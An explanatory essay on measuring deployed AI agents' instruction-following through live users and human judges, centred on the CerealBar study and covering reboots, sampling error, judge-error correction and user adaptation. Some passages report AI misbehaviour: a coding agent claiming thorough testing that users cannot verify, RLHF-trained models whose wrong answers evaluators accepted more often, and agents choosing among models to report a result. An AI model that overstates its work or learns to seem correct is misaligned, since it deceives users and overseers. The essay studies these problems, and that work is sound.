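# Evaluating deployed AI agents through live sessions with human users and human judges

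## What live evaluation measures and how a session runs

In live evaluation, people use an AI agent for a while, and human judges assess how well it followed instructions. An agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by taking a series of actions in a game, on a computer or in the physical world. A coding agent, for instance, edits files and runs commands in a software project. The usual alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with prepared answers or tests, which a program can score without users. Live evaluation is slower and more expensive, but the instructions come from people who want something done and who react to what the agent does.

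An instruction is a user's request in ordinary language. A session is one continuous interaction between a user and an agent, and it contains one or more instructions. A round is a period in which developers deploy one fixed version of the agent, meaning they make it available to users. They keep the version fixed so that the round's results don't average over several versions. After a round, they may retrain the agent and deploy it again.

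The running example is Suhr and Artzi's (2022) experiment in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*. They deployed an agent for eleven rounds in a game called CerealBar, collecting 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions for about $16,000. Their main measure was instruction execution accuracy, the estimated share of users' instructions that the agent carried out correctly, as judged by humans.

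### Why people have to judge

A program can score an agent automatically if it has a human's execution of the same instruction to compare with. For *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (2019), Suhr, Yan and colleagues recorded 1,202 CerealBar games between two humans, so every instruction came with a human's execution of it. A program could then check whether the agent ended up with the same cards selected as the human. In live use, the user types a new instruction in a new situation, and only the agent acts on it. Suhr and Artzi had no human demonstrations for these instructions, so they could not compute accuracy automatically and paid people to judge.

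The program has no record of the user's intention, because a human leader's plan stays in their head. In a variant of the game, described in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) swapped the roles, so that the computer gave the instructions and humans followed them. The computer made an explicit plan before wording each instruction, so a program could compare the human's path with that plan.

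Matching answers against references that evaluators write afterwards can mislead. *Experiments in Evaluating Interactive Spoken Language Systems* (Polifroni, Hirschman and colleagues, 1992) describes a flight-information system that was asked for flights "by six seat airplane" and interpreted "by six" as before six o'clock. No flight satisfied either reading, so the empty answer matched the empty reference and counted as correct. Many instructions can also be carried out well in several ways. An instruction follower can walk around a pond on either side, and a programmer can fix most bugs in more than one way.

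An evaluator cannot simply replay an old conversation to test a new agent, because what a user says next depends on the agent's reply. In *Subject-Based Evaluation Measures for Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, Price, Hirschman and colleagues describe a traveler who wants to go to Dallas next Sunday. The reply "Boston" makes sense if the system has asked where the traveler is leaving from, but it is puzzling if the system has asked for both a departure and a destination. An agent's errors cause a similar problem in the game CerealBar. When Suhr and colleagues had their best model play recorded games from the beginning, its mistakes made 82% of the instructions in their development set impossible to follow.

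The tasks also change as users learn what an agent can do and adjust their requests to match. In the 2019 study, human leaders wrote 8.5 tokens (roughly, words) per instruction to automated followers and 12.3 to human ones. They used 578 different words with automated followers and 1,037 with human ones. Over the eleven rounds of the later experiment, the share of instructions asking for several cards at once fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Accuracy in live use therefore reflects only the requests that these users chose to make of this agent, and it can rise because the agent got better or because the requests got easier.

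### One session of CerealBar

CerealBar takes place on a three-dimensional map of hexagonal cells with trees, houses and ponds. Cards lie on the ground, each with a color, shape and count, such as three green stars. The players score a point when exactly three cards are selected and all three differ in color, shape and count. Stepping onto a card selects it and stepping onto it again deselects it, so players can spoil a set by walking over the wrong card.

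The leader sees the whole map and decides which set to collect, while the follower has only a first-person view. Under the original rules, the leader gets five steps and 45 seconds per turn, and the follower gets ten steps and 15 seconds, so a leader who tries to do everything alone wastes most of the pair's movement. Both players start with six turns and gain more when they complete a set. If they score nothing in those turns, the game ends early. Games that go well last longer and produce more instructions, so a random sample of instructions will overrepresent them.

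In Suhr and Artzi's experiment, the leader was always a human and the follower was always the agent. The leader types instructions, such as this one from the 2019 recordings, "turn left and head toward the yellow hearts, but don't pick them up yet", which prepares for a set the leader has not started on. Several instructions can wait in a queue, but the follower receives them one at a time. The agent then chooses a series of actions from forward, backward, left, right, and stop. Choosing stop marks the instruction as complete.

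Meanwhile, the leader watches and can press a button for approval or disapproval at any moment, several times between two steps or not at all. If the execution is going badly wrong, the leader can reboot the follower, which ends the execution, records a disapproval and clears the queue. Suhr and Artzi asked leaders to do this sparingly, when they expected a mistake that would be hard to correct. After the game, the leader rates their agreement with three statements, including "The follower completed all the tasks I instructed them to do".

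For each instruction, the log holds the text and a trace of the execution. The trace consists of two timed lists, one for the agent's actions and one for the leader's button presses:

$$(o_1, a_1, t_1), \dots, (o_m, a_m, t_m) \qquad (f_1, s_1), \dots, (f_n, s_n)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the follower could observe before its $i$-th action, $a_i$ is the action, and $t_i$ is the clock time at which the leader began to see it. Each $f_j$ is a press of the approve or disapprove button, at time $s_j$. The lists have different lengths because leaders press when they like. An invented trace for "turn right and get the blue circle" might look like this:

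| Seconds | Agent's action | Leader's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | turn right | |
| 0.9 | forward | |
| 1.4 | | approve |
| 1.8 | forward, onto a red card | |
| 2.3 | | disapprove |
| 2.5 | | disapprove |
| 2.7 | forward, onto the blue circle | |
| 3.6 | stop | |

The two disapprovals are probably about the red card, though the leader may have disliked the whole route. The trace doesn't record what the leader wanted. The agent reached the right card but disturbed another one on the way, so someone has to decide whether it carried out the instruction.

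### Three kinds of human evidence

The button presses are real-time feedback, which signals a user's approval or disapproval while the agent is still acting. The agreement statements are post-session ratings, which the user gives after the agent has finished. For the accuracy figure, Suhr and Artzi instead collected post-hoc judgments by asking people to assess recorded executions after the session. The judges were experienced players from the same pool of paid workers. They saw the instruction, an animation of the execution and a list of the cards the follower had reached. For seven cents a judgment, they answered whether the follower had executed the instruction correctly and which errors from a fixed list it had made. The accuracy estimate combines these judgments with the number of rebooted instructions, which all count as failures.

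| | Who gives it | When | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time feedback | The user | While the agent acts | The agent's behavior at about that moment |
| Post-session rating | The user | After the agent has finished | The whole session, or one finished piece of work |
| Post-hoc judgment | A person asked to judge | Later, from the log | One recorded execution of one instruction |

A leader and a judge can disagree about an execution without either misjudging it. For example, if a leader means the green card but types "blue", the follower may fetch the blue one. The leader then presses disapprove, while a judge who sees only the text marks the execution correct. This matters in practice, since Suhr and Artzi traced over a third of the remaining missed-card errors to poorly written instructions.

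Ratings of whole sessions also differ from judgments of single instructions, and in this experiment the accuracy on instructions could not have been inferred from the ratings. Estimated accuracy in the last round was about 82%, and games across the experiment averaged about fourteen instructions. If failures were independent, only about 6% of fourteen-instruction games would have had none. Yet in about 60% of games, leaders agreed that the follower had completed all its tasks. Perhaps failures clustered in a few bad games, or leaders forgave errors that a second instruction had corrected.

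Researchers on spoken dialogue systems were already measuring these quantities separately in the 1990s. Polifroni and colleagues had 115 logged pairs of queries and responses judged by seven evaluators, who agreed unanimously on 82% of them. They then compared two versions of their flight system with live subjects, recording whether each subject reported a solution, whether it was correct, and how satisfied the subject was. With the version that guessed more freely, subjects reported a solution every time, but 10% of those solutions were wrong, even though the subjects thought they had finished. Price and colleagues also listed satisfaction, rated from 1 to 5, and correctness of the answer as separate measures, and proposed testing whether the two correlate. In 1997, *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, presented a formal model in which task success is one predictor of satisfaction.

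### A session with a coding agent

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied more than 36,000 sessions on a web platform built around OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They call the period between a user's command and the agent stopping a work segment. At the end of each segment, the chat window shows a prompt to rate the agent's performance from one to five stars. A session consists of one or more segments, and the median user sends ten messages.

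In one example of the interface, the agent has built a small web application with a login page, access control and a user profile. In its closing message, the agent lists these features, says that "all functionality has been thoroughly tested", and calls the system production-ready. The star rating appears below this message. A CerealBar leader has just watched the follower walk to the card, whereas this user has a list of claims and would have to read the code or try to break into the application to check the one about security.

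A second difficulty is the amount of work a judge has to review. In the human games from 2019, a follower took an average of 8.5 actions per instruction, which a judge can watch in seconds. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to logging. Its totals come to about nine tool calls per user prompt, where a tool call is one operation such as editing a file or running a command. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted almost an hour. For coding agents that run on GitHub's servers, *AgentLogs* (2026) reports totals that work out to about 45 tool calls per session, where a session is one execution of the agent. Someone judging such work afterwards has to read a log of tens of thousands of tokens and also understand the project.

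Much of the agent's work happens out of the user's sight. Baumann and colleagues found that in 48% of the sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that does part of the work and reports back. Users can hardly judge steps they never saw. The logs contain more than the user sees. Those in *AgentLogs* include the developer's request, the agent's reasoning, and each operation with its result. They also link to the pull request, the proposed code change that comes out of the session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 sessions with a similar structure of prompts, responses and tool calls. But some logs are less complete than others. Only about 6,600 of the SWE-chat sessions include reasoning traces, and some other collections have their prompts removed before release, so a judge can't compare the agent's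 work with what the user asked for.

It is also less clear what counts as one instruction. A CerealBar instruction ends when the follower stops, and the next one usually concerns another card. In SWE-chat, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, often with a correction or a report that something had failed. An evaluator has to decide whether a correction is a new instruction or evidence that the previous one failed, and that decision changes the measured accuracy.

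Unlike ordinary users, the CerealBar workers also had a financial reason to give feedback. To enter and stay in the better-paid group, they had to give feedback on more than 75% of their instructions. On the OpenHands platform, rating was optional, and users rated only about 5% of sessions.

The share of an agent's code that users keep is an ambiguous measure of its quality. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote overall ended up in users' commits, the changes saved to a project's history. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code. The agent's work may have been better in those sessions or, as they point out, users may have been looking less closely. I lean towards the second explanation, since code from those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as code that humans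 wrote themselves.

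## Scoring instruction executions with human judges

To score a round, Suhr and Artzi had people judge a random sample of 800 instructions that the agent had completed. The rounds averaged about 4,200 instructions, so this was roughly one in five. For each execution, judges looked at the instruction's text, the animation and the list of cards, then ticked any errors that applied, such as missing a card or taking an inefficient route. These labels help developers see what to fix. For example, when the agent picked up an extra card, that card usually shared a property with the target or lay closer to where the agent had started.

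All players first passed a tutorial and a quiz on the rules. Only workers in the expert group could judge, and joining it required two games with a score above zero and frequent feedback to the follower. Of the 108 qualified workers, 65 reached and kept expert status. They clearly understood the game, but Suhr and Artzi report no test of how accurately they judged recorded executions. Each judgment cost seven cents, and judging a round's sample cost under $80, including second and third opinions.

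Three workers judged about 20% of the executions, and in 3.6% of those cases they reached no consensus. Suhr and Artzi take this as a sign of very high agreement. They don't define consensus, though, and three people answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority. If "no consensus" means that the three weren't unanimous, agreement was high. Judges who made independent mistakes would then each have been wrong only about 1% of the time. If judges could also answer that they were unsure, and "no consensus" means a three-way split, the 3.6% figure is much weaker evidence of agreement.

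High agreement is also easy to reach when most executions are good. Three judges who ignored the animation and each answered "correct" at random 90% of the time would still be unanimous in 73% of cases. Agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that judges share. All three see the same text and animation, so they could all misread an instruction like "now get the other one", which depends on something the leader typed earlier, in the same way.

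### Counting the executions that users stopped

Leaving out reboots would flatter the agent, so Suhr and Artzi count each one as a failure:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{judged correct}}{\text{judged}} \times \frac{\text{completed}}{\text{completed} + \text{rebooted}}$$

They leave out instructions that the end of a game cut short.

Some invented counts, chosen to match the published results, show how this works. In the last round, leaders rebooted 8.7% of instructions. If judges accepted 719 of the 800 executions they saw, then

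$$\frac{719}{800} \times (1 - 0.087) = 0.899 \times 0.913 = 0.821$$

or 82.1%, against 89.9% without the adjustment. In the first round, leaders rebooted 15.2% of instructions. Accepting 629 of 800 gives 78.6% before the adjustment and 66.7% after it. So the gain over the eleven rounds is 15.4 points with the adjustment and only about 11 without it.

The adjusted figure is better for comparing rounds, because leaders may become more or less patient over time. A patient leader lets a bad execution run to the end, where a judge marks it wrong, instead of rebooting it. The adjusted figure counts one failure in either case, but unadjusted accuracy would drop if leaders became more patient, even with the same agent.

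The weak point is the assumption that rebooted executions were all failures. A leader might reboot after noticing a typo in the instruction, or stop a follower that was taking an odd route to the right card. If some rebooted executions were in fact fine, accuracy was higher than published, and the gain depends on when those mistaken reboots happened:

| Rebooted executions that were actually correct | First round | Last round | Gain in points |
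|---|---|---|---|
| None, as Suhr and Artzi assume | 66.7% | 82.1% | 15.4 |
| 20% in both rounds | 69.7% | 83.8% | 14.1 |
| 20% in the first round only | 69.7% | 82.1% | 12.4 |
| 20% in the last round only | 66.7% | 83.8% | 17.1 |
| All, in both rounds | 81.9% | 90.8% | 8.9 |

The gain is sizable even under the absurd assumption in the last row. Evaluators could narrow the range by having judges review a few dozen rebooted executions, although the judges would have to guess how each would have ended.

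### How much the figure varies by chance

Suhr and Artzi give the two accuracies as 66.7 ± 1.5 and 82.1 ± 1.1. They computed these margins with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and measures how much the result varies. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives 1.4 points for the share that judges accepted in the first round and 1.1 in the last. Multiplying by the completed share reduces these to about 1.2 and 1.0, so the published margins are close to one standard error. A 95% interval would extend about 2.4 points each way in the first round and 1.9 in the last, both small next to the 15.4-point gain.

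This formula treats the 800 instructions as independent, and they aren't. Some leaders write more clearly than others, and one wrong turn can spoil the next few instructions in a game. As a result, instructions from the same user tend to succeed or fail together, and each additional one adds less information than an instruction from someone new. The standard way to express this is the design effect:

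$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of judged instructions per user, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes from the same user, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the total number of judged instructions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent instructions that would be equally informative.

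A round had about 300 games, and each worker could play about eight of them, so 40 users is a realistic guess. Suppose each user contributed 20 of the 800 judged instructions and $\rho$ is 0.05. The design effect is then 1.95, and the effective sample size is about 410. The 95% margin in the first round grows from 2.4 points to 3.4, or to 4.1 if $\rho$ is 0.1.

Judging more instructions from the same people helps little. If judges assessed all 4,200 instructions in the round, the effective sample size would rise only to about 680. It could never exceed 40/0.05, or 800, however many instructions these 40 users typed. Any leftover money is generally better spent on recruiting more users.

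Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in agent benchmarks that covered few scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of these benchmarks' model rankings by at most 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The bootstrap can account for all this if it resamples whole users, with everything they typed, instead of single instructions. When the same users take part in two rounds, it should also keep each user's rounds together, so that some of the variation between users cancels out of the difference between rounds.

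### Correcting for judges' mistakes

A larger sample doesn't help if the judges are wrong. Two rates describe their mistakes. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct executions that judges accept, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect executions that they reject. If the agent is really correct on a share $\theta$ of completed instructions, judges will accept a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

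The first term covers good executions that judges accept, and the second covers bad ones that get past them. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers, and the algebra is the same for human judges. The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well judges tell good executions from bad ones. It is 1 for perfect judges and 0 for judges who accept good and bad executions equally often. No correction is possible when it is 0.

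Suppose the CerealBar judges accepted 95% of correct executions and rejected 80% of incorrect ones. These rates are invented, since nobody measured the real ones. J is then 0.75. Judges accepted 89.9% of executions in the last round, so the true share would be

$$\frac{0.899 + 0.80 - 1}{0.75} = 0.932$$

The reboot adjustment would raise accuracy from 82.1% to 85.1%. It raises accuracy because most executions were good, so judges had many more chances to reject a good execution than to accept a bad one.

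To estimate the two rates, an evaluator needs some executions whose correctness is already known. Suhr and Artzi had these, because they also ran each version of the agent on instructions from recorded human games and could score those runs with a program. Showing some of those runs to the judges would have given at least a rough estimate.

Specificity is hard to estimate precisely when the agent is good, because few executions are wrong. If an agent is right 90% of the time, only 20 of 200 checked executions are wrong. If judges reject 16 of those 20, the estimated specificity is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. Using the two ends of that interval in the formula gives a range of 90.3% to 94.1% for the last round, even if everything else is known exactly.

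Evaluators can get more bad examples by planting them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a specificity of 0.44, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a J of only 0.34. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so rates measured this way may not apply to natural errors.

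The correction matters most for rare outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. Correcting a raw match rate of about 20% changed it by less than a percentage point. Correcting a raw rate of 5% would reduce it to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches would be false. An agent's measured failure rate would need a similarly large correction if failures were rare.

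The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that monitored transaction agents in real use and flagged nothing in one batch, which made the formula useless there. Only independent human checks could have shown how much the monitor had missed. In batches where it did flag something, the units didn't match, because the estimate that it caught about 20% of failures referred to types of failure, while its verdicts were about single turns. Human judging has the same pitfall, because error rates measured on whole sessions can't correct verdicts on single instructions.

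### Comparing versions of an agent

If judges make mistakes at the same rates for two versions A and B, the difference between the versions shrinks by a factor of J:

$$p_B - p_A = J(\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

The better version still scores higher. With the invented rates above, a real gain of 15 points on completed instructions would appear as 11.25, as in the invented counts. After the reboot adjustment, the true gain over the eleven rounds would be almost 19 points, compared with the published 15.4.

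Judges' errors distort a comparison much more when their error rates differ between versions. Suppose both versions are correct on 80% of completed instructions, and judges accept 95% of the correct executions from each. Judges reject 80% of the old version's mistakes, which are obvious, but only 60% of the new version's, which look more plausible. They then accept 80% of the old version's executions and 84% of the new version's, a four-point difference even though the two are equally accurate. If the new version were correct on only 78%, judges would still accept 82.9% of its executions and rank it above the old version.

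Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal with model judges and biology questions that had known answers. The language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than a second model, Qwen 2.5. Two judging models were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers, with J at 0.09 and 0.18, than in Qwen's, with J at 0.38 and 0.53. Their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting Gemma's and Qwen's scores with one shared set of error rates increased that deficit to between 22 and 33 points. The best method, which used separate labeled answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

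Developers who retrain an agent every round therefore need to check the judges again on each new version. This is expensive, so it is tempting to use one set of error rates for all versions. Fiedler recommends at least reporting J for each version and the difference in J between versions.

Rule-based scoring can also err unevenly. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) reports a human review of GPT 5.5's runs on 165 website tasks. The agent kept notes on its progress, had a budget of 15 or 25 actions, and worked with or without a written guide to the task. A program scored every run, and people reviewed the ones it marked as failures. They changed a verdict only if the state of the website, the screenshots or other records showed that the agent had done the task. The agent's notes could not override that evidence.

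| Setting | Program accepted | After human review | Share of successes the program caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 | 58 | 84% |
| 15 actions, guide | 49 | 61 | 80% |
| 25 actions, no guide | 43 | 57 | 75% |
| 25 actions, guide | 51 | 63 | 81% |

(The last column assumes that every run the program accepted was a real success.)

Reviewers changed 47 verdicts from failure to success. In one of these runs, the agent had worked out a driving time but then ended with an invalid command. Reviewers left other failures unchanged, including a run in which the agent had entered the right dates for a sales report and recorded substantial progress in its notes, but had never run the report.

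The review changed some comparisons as well as the scores. With 15 actions, the program scored the agent equally with and without the guide, but after review the agent had succeeded on three more tasks with the guide. Without the guide, the agent appeared to succeed on six fewer tasks when given a larger budget. After review the difference was one task, so most of the apparent harm came from the program's scoring.

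These differences are all tentative, since each setting had one run per task and the effect of the guide was not statistically significant. The review could raise a score but never lower it, so the corrected scores are too high if the program accepted any bad runs. Gan and colleagues sent ambiguous cases to a second reviewer but do not report how often reviewers agreed.

### When training makes mistakes harder to spot

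Judges' error rates could also drift because of how developers train an agent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. In practice, an automatic stand-in for human raters usually gives the approval. They used tasks with known answers so they could measure the evaluators' mistakes. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests.

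Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after training, but correctness barely changed. To compare mistakes fairly, Wen and colleagues looked at problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. For the reading questions, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one kind of training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The evaluators' specificity on programs therefore fell from about 70% to 52%. If half of an agent's programs were wrong, that fall alone would raise its apparent accuracy by nine percentage points.

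The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so their effort hadn't dropped. But the trained model's code was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll have since criticized the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward model, which stood in for human approval, was not given the passage, so a model trained this way could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model in one of the reading setups, training raised accuracy from 49% to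 72%. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators don't have time to read everything either.

The critics did not rerun the human study, and they reran only one of the three training setups. The finding that people accepted more of these particular models' mistakes therefore still stands. But it is now doubtful that ordinary RLHF produces such models, and evaluators shouldn't assume the effect is the same size in current agents. The human study is more useful to an evaluator than the training result, because it shows that judges' specificity can drop by about 20 points between two versions of the same model without anyone noticing from the approval rates.

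The CerealBar follower also learned from users' approval, so something similar could have happened there, but it seems unlikely to have mattered much. The judges saw the whole path and a list of the cards, so a wrong execution had few ways to look right. A coding agent that writes its own account of what it did has far more ways to appear correct when it is wrong.

### Longer and more specialized work

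Judges can still agree on a simple verdict when tasks are much longer. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI used a written checklist to judge computer tasks that spanned several applications. Pairs of them agreed in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the agent, on whether the agent had completed the whole task. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.77 and 0.88.

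Finding where a long run went wrong is much harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students traced failures in runs that averaged 156 steps. Pairs of students picked the same step as the origin of the failure only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed more often on which role in the agent's workflow was responsible, but still only 66.1% of the time. So evaluators of long tasks can probably keep something like CerealBar's yes-or-no verdict, but error analysis needs several annotators and a way to settle their disagreements.

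Cost is the more immediate obstacle. In *Counsel* (2026), people took about 20 minutes to review an agent's log and the errors a model had flagged in it for a customer-service task, and about 30 minutes for a data-analysis task. At CerealBar workers' average pay of $21.85 an hour, 800 reviews of that length would cost between $5,800 and $8,700, compared with $56 for 800 CerealBar judgments.

Having a model read the log first can save time. The failed searches in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, so Claude Opus 4.6 proposed likely error locations, and an annotator checked each one and could move or discard it. However, an annotator who starts from a list of proposed errors may well miss one that isn't on it. Each run also had only one annotator, so agreement couldn't be measured.

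Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields judge whether each of 40 data analyses by AI agents contained a major error. Their agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When judges agree this little, one reviewer's opinion of an analysis is weak evidence, and even the majority opinion of three isn't very reliable.

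A majority of the reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses. Yet Miao and colleagues had given agents opposing beliefs about each question, and those agents often reported opposite conclusions from the same data. Each agent had tried 100 statistical models and picked one to report. The reviewers saw a summary of only that model. Its methods could be sound even if the agent had chosen it for its result, so a judge would need to see the other 99 to detect such a choice.

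## Tracking accuracy across rounds and separating agent gains from user adaptation

One round of judging measures how one version of an agent did with one group of users. To find out whether the agent is improving, the developer has to repeat the measurement on later versions. By then the users have changed too, so accuracy might well rise even if the developer redeployed the same agent every round.

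### The eleven-round study

Suhr and Artzi trained their first CerealBar agent on 8,790 instructions from 456 games between humans. After each round, they converted the leaders' button presses into training rewards and retrained the agent from scratch on all the data collected so far to produce the next version. So the same games tested one version and helped train the next. This doesn't inflate the live results, because each version was tested on a round's instructions before they were used for training. But those instructions aren't a fair test of later versions.

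The limit of about eight games per worker in each round makes rounds easier to compare. Without it, a few enthusiasts could supply most of a round's games, and their arrival or departure would look like a change in the agent. The limit doesn't guarantee that the same people play in every round, though.

Over the eleven rounds, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and the average game score rose from 3.3 to 5.3. The score is weaker evidence that the agent improved, because leaders also collect cards and may have learned to plan better. Accuracy began to level off after the sixth round. Suhr and Artzi suspect that the model had reached its limits, which is plausible for a small network that learned its vocabulary from scratch.

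The agent's average score on instructions from recorded human games also rose, from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4. A program gave credit only if the agent selected the right cards, and less credit the farther it stopped from where the human had stopped. Users couldn't have adapted these instructions to the agent, so the agent itself must have improved. But people wrote them for human followers, and the result doesn't show how much of the 15.4-point gain in live use came from the agent.

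### What users did differently

Instructions stayed about the same length, averaging 8.6 tokens. In reference games, where one player describes a picture for another to pick out, descriptions usually get shorter as players gain experience. The content of CerealBar instructions did change:

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions naming no card | 12.0% | 7.7% |
| Instructions naming one card | 81.5% | 88.7% |
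| Instructions naming several cards | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Instructions mentioning an object such as a tree or pond | 17.9% | 13.5% |
| Follower's steps per completed set | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Leader's steps per completed set | 10.0 | 8.9 |

Suhr and Artzi suggest that instructions without a card waste time, while those with several cards can cause a chain of errors that the leader must undo. The step counts show that leaders handed more work to the agent.

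The shift towards single cards probably explains only a small part of the gain. About 7% of instructions moved into that group. The study doesn't report accuracy by number of cards, but if we guess that the agent was 20 points more accurate on single-card instructions than on the others, the move would add about 1.4 points to overall accuracy. Users may also have picked easier cards or worded their instructions more clearly, and these counts wouldn't show either change.

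### Bringing back the first agent

To measure user adaptation directly, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents at the same time after the eleven rounds. They assigned the agents at random and didn't tell users which agent they had. Over 571 games with 7,784 instructions, the first agent's accuracy was 70.4% and the last agent's was 83.6%.

Accuracy can be written as $A(v, u)$, where $v$ is the agent's version and $u$ is the users' experience, either new ($N$) or experienced ($E$). The total difference then splits into two parts:

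$$\underbrace{A(11,E)-A(1,N)}_{16.9} = \underbrace{A(11,E)-A(1,E)}_{13.2} + \underbrace{A(1,E)-A(1,N)}_{3.7}$$

The agent accounts for 13.2 points and the users for 3.7, or about a fifth of the total. (The total is 16.9 points instead of 15.4 because the last agent did slightly better in this deployment than in round eleven.)

The users' contribution is much less certain, relative to its size, than the agent's. The accuracies come from 400 judged instructions, presumably for each agent. If leaders rebooted each agent about as often as before, both contributions have a 95% margin of error of roughly four points, which puts the agent's between 9 and 17 points and the users' between zero and almost 8. Allowing for similarities between instructions from the same user would widen these ranges.

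A later experiment provides some evidence that user adaptation contributed to the gains. Suhr and Artzi started it with an agent built by the same method from the same amount of human data, and this agent scored 70.6% in its first round, when many of the workers had presumably played before. However, both estimates of adaptation use the same 66.7% baseline, so if that figure was low by chance, both are too high.

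The 3.7 points may not be due to learning alone. Weaker players might have dropped out, or judges might have become more lenient. The 13.2-point difference is more reliable because both agents drew users from the same pool at the same time.

### The combination nobody observed

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Last agent | no data | 83.6% |

The empty cell, for new users with the last agent, matters most to a developer about to release that agent to the public. If experience helps equally with both agents, new users would get 83.6 − 3.7, or 79.9%. But experience might help more with a better agent, which can do more with a well-written instruction. Suppose new users would get only 75%. The agent's improvement would then add 8.3 points for them, and experience would add 8.6 points with the last agent. These gains also add up to 16.9 points,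 so this split is consistent with the published data.

An experiment on image generation shows how much the choice of split can matter. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) had 1,893 people try to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts. They randomly gave some participants DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3. Afterwards they ran each group's prompts through both models and used a program to score how similar the images were to the target, which gave them scores for all four combinations of prompt group and model.

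People using the newer model scored 0.0164 higher. Running prompts written for the old model on the new one raised scores by 0.0084, so Jahani and colleagues attribute 51% of the improvement to the model and the rest to users adapting their prompts. But the adapted prompts made no detectable difference on the old model. Comparing the two models only on adapted prompts, as the CerealBar redeployment did, would have attributed nearly all of the gain to the model.

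CerealBar instructions mostly name a card, so users may gain less by adapting them than by adapting a description of a picture. Still, the agent's 13.2-point gain was measured with people who already had plenty of practice, and it could be smaller with new users.

By the end, the workers may also have formed habits that suited the most recent agents in particular. Some of those habits could be unhelpful with the first agent, which would make the last agent look better by comparison. People who had played the same number of games with only the first agent might have done better than 70.4% with it.

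Filling the empty cell would have been fairly cheap. At the study's average costs, it would have taken about $1,200 in games, judgments and qualification payments to have 60 new workers per agent play two games each and judges assess 20 instructions from each worker. With the moderate similarity between one user's instructions assumed earlier, this would measure the difference between the agents to within about four points. Suhr and Artzi do list the arrival of completely new users as a question for further study.

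### Other studies that brought back an old version

Kojima and colleagues ran 14 rounds of the reversed game, in which the computer instructs and a human follows. They collected 27,031 instructions over 1,445 games for $2,895. Task completion, the share of the computer's plans that followers carried out, rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. In the last round, they deployed the first model alongside the latest one, mixing the two at random.

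A third model was trained on the first model's data, but with as many updates as the latest model. It reached 49.6%, compared with 45.1% for the first model and 79.4% for the latest. Longer training alone, without new user data, could therefore account for 4.5 of the 34.3 points between the first and latest models. The CerealBar follower study had no such control.

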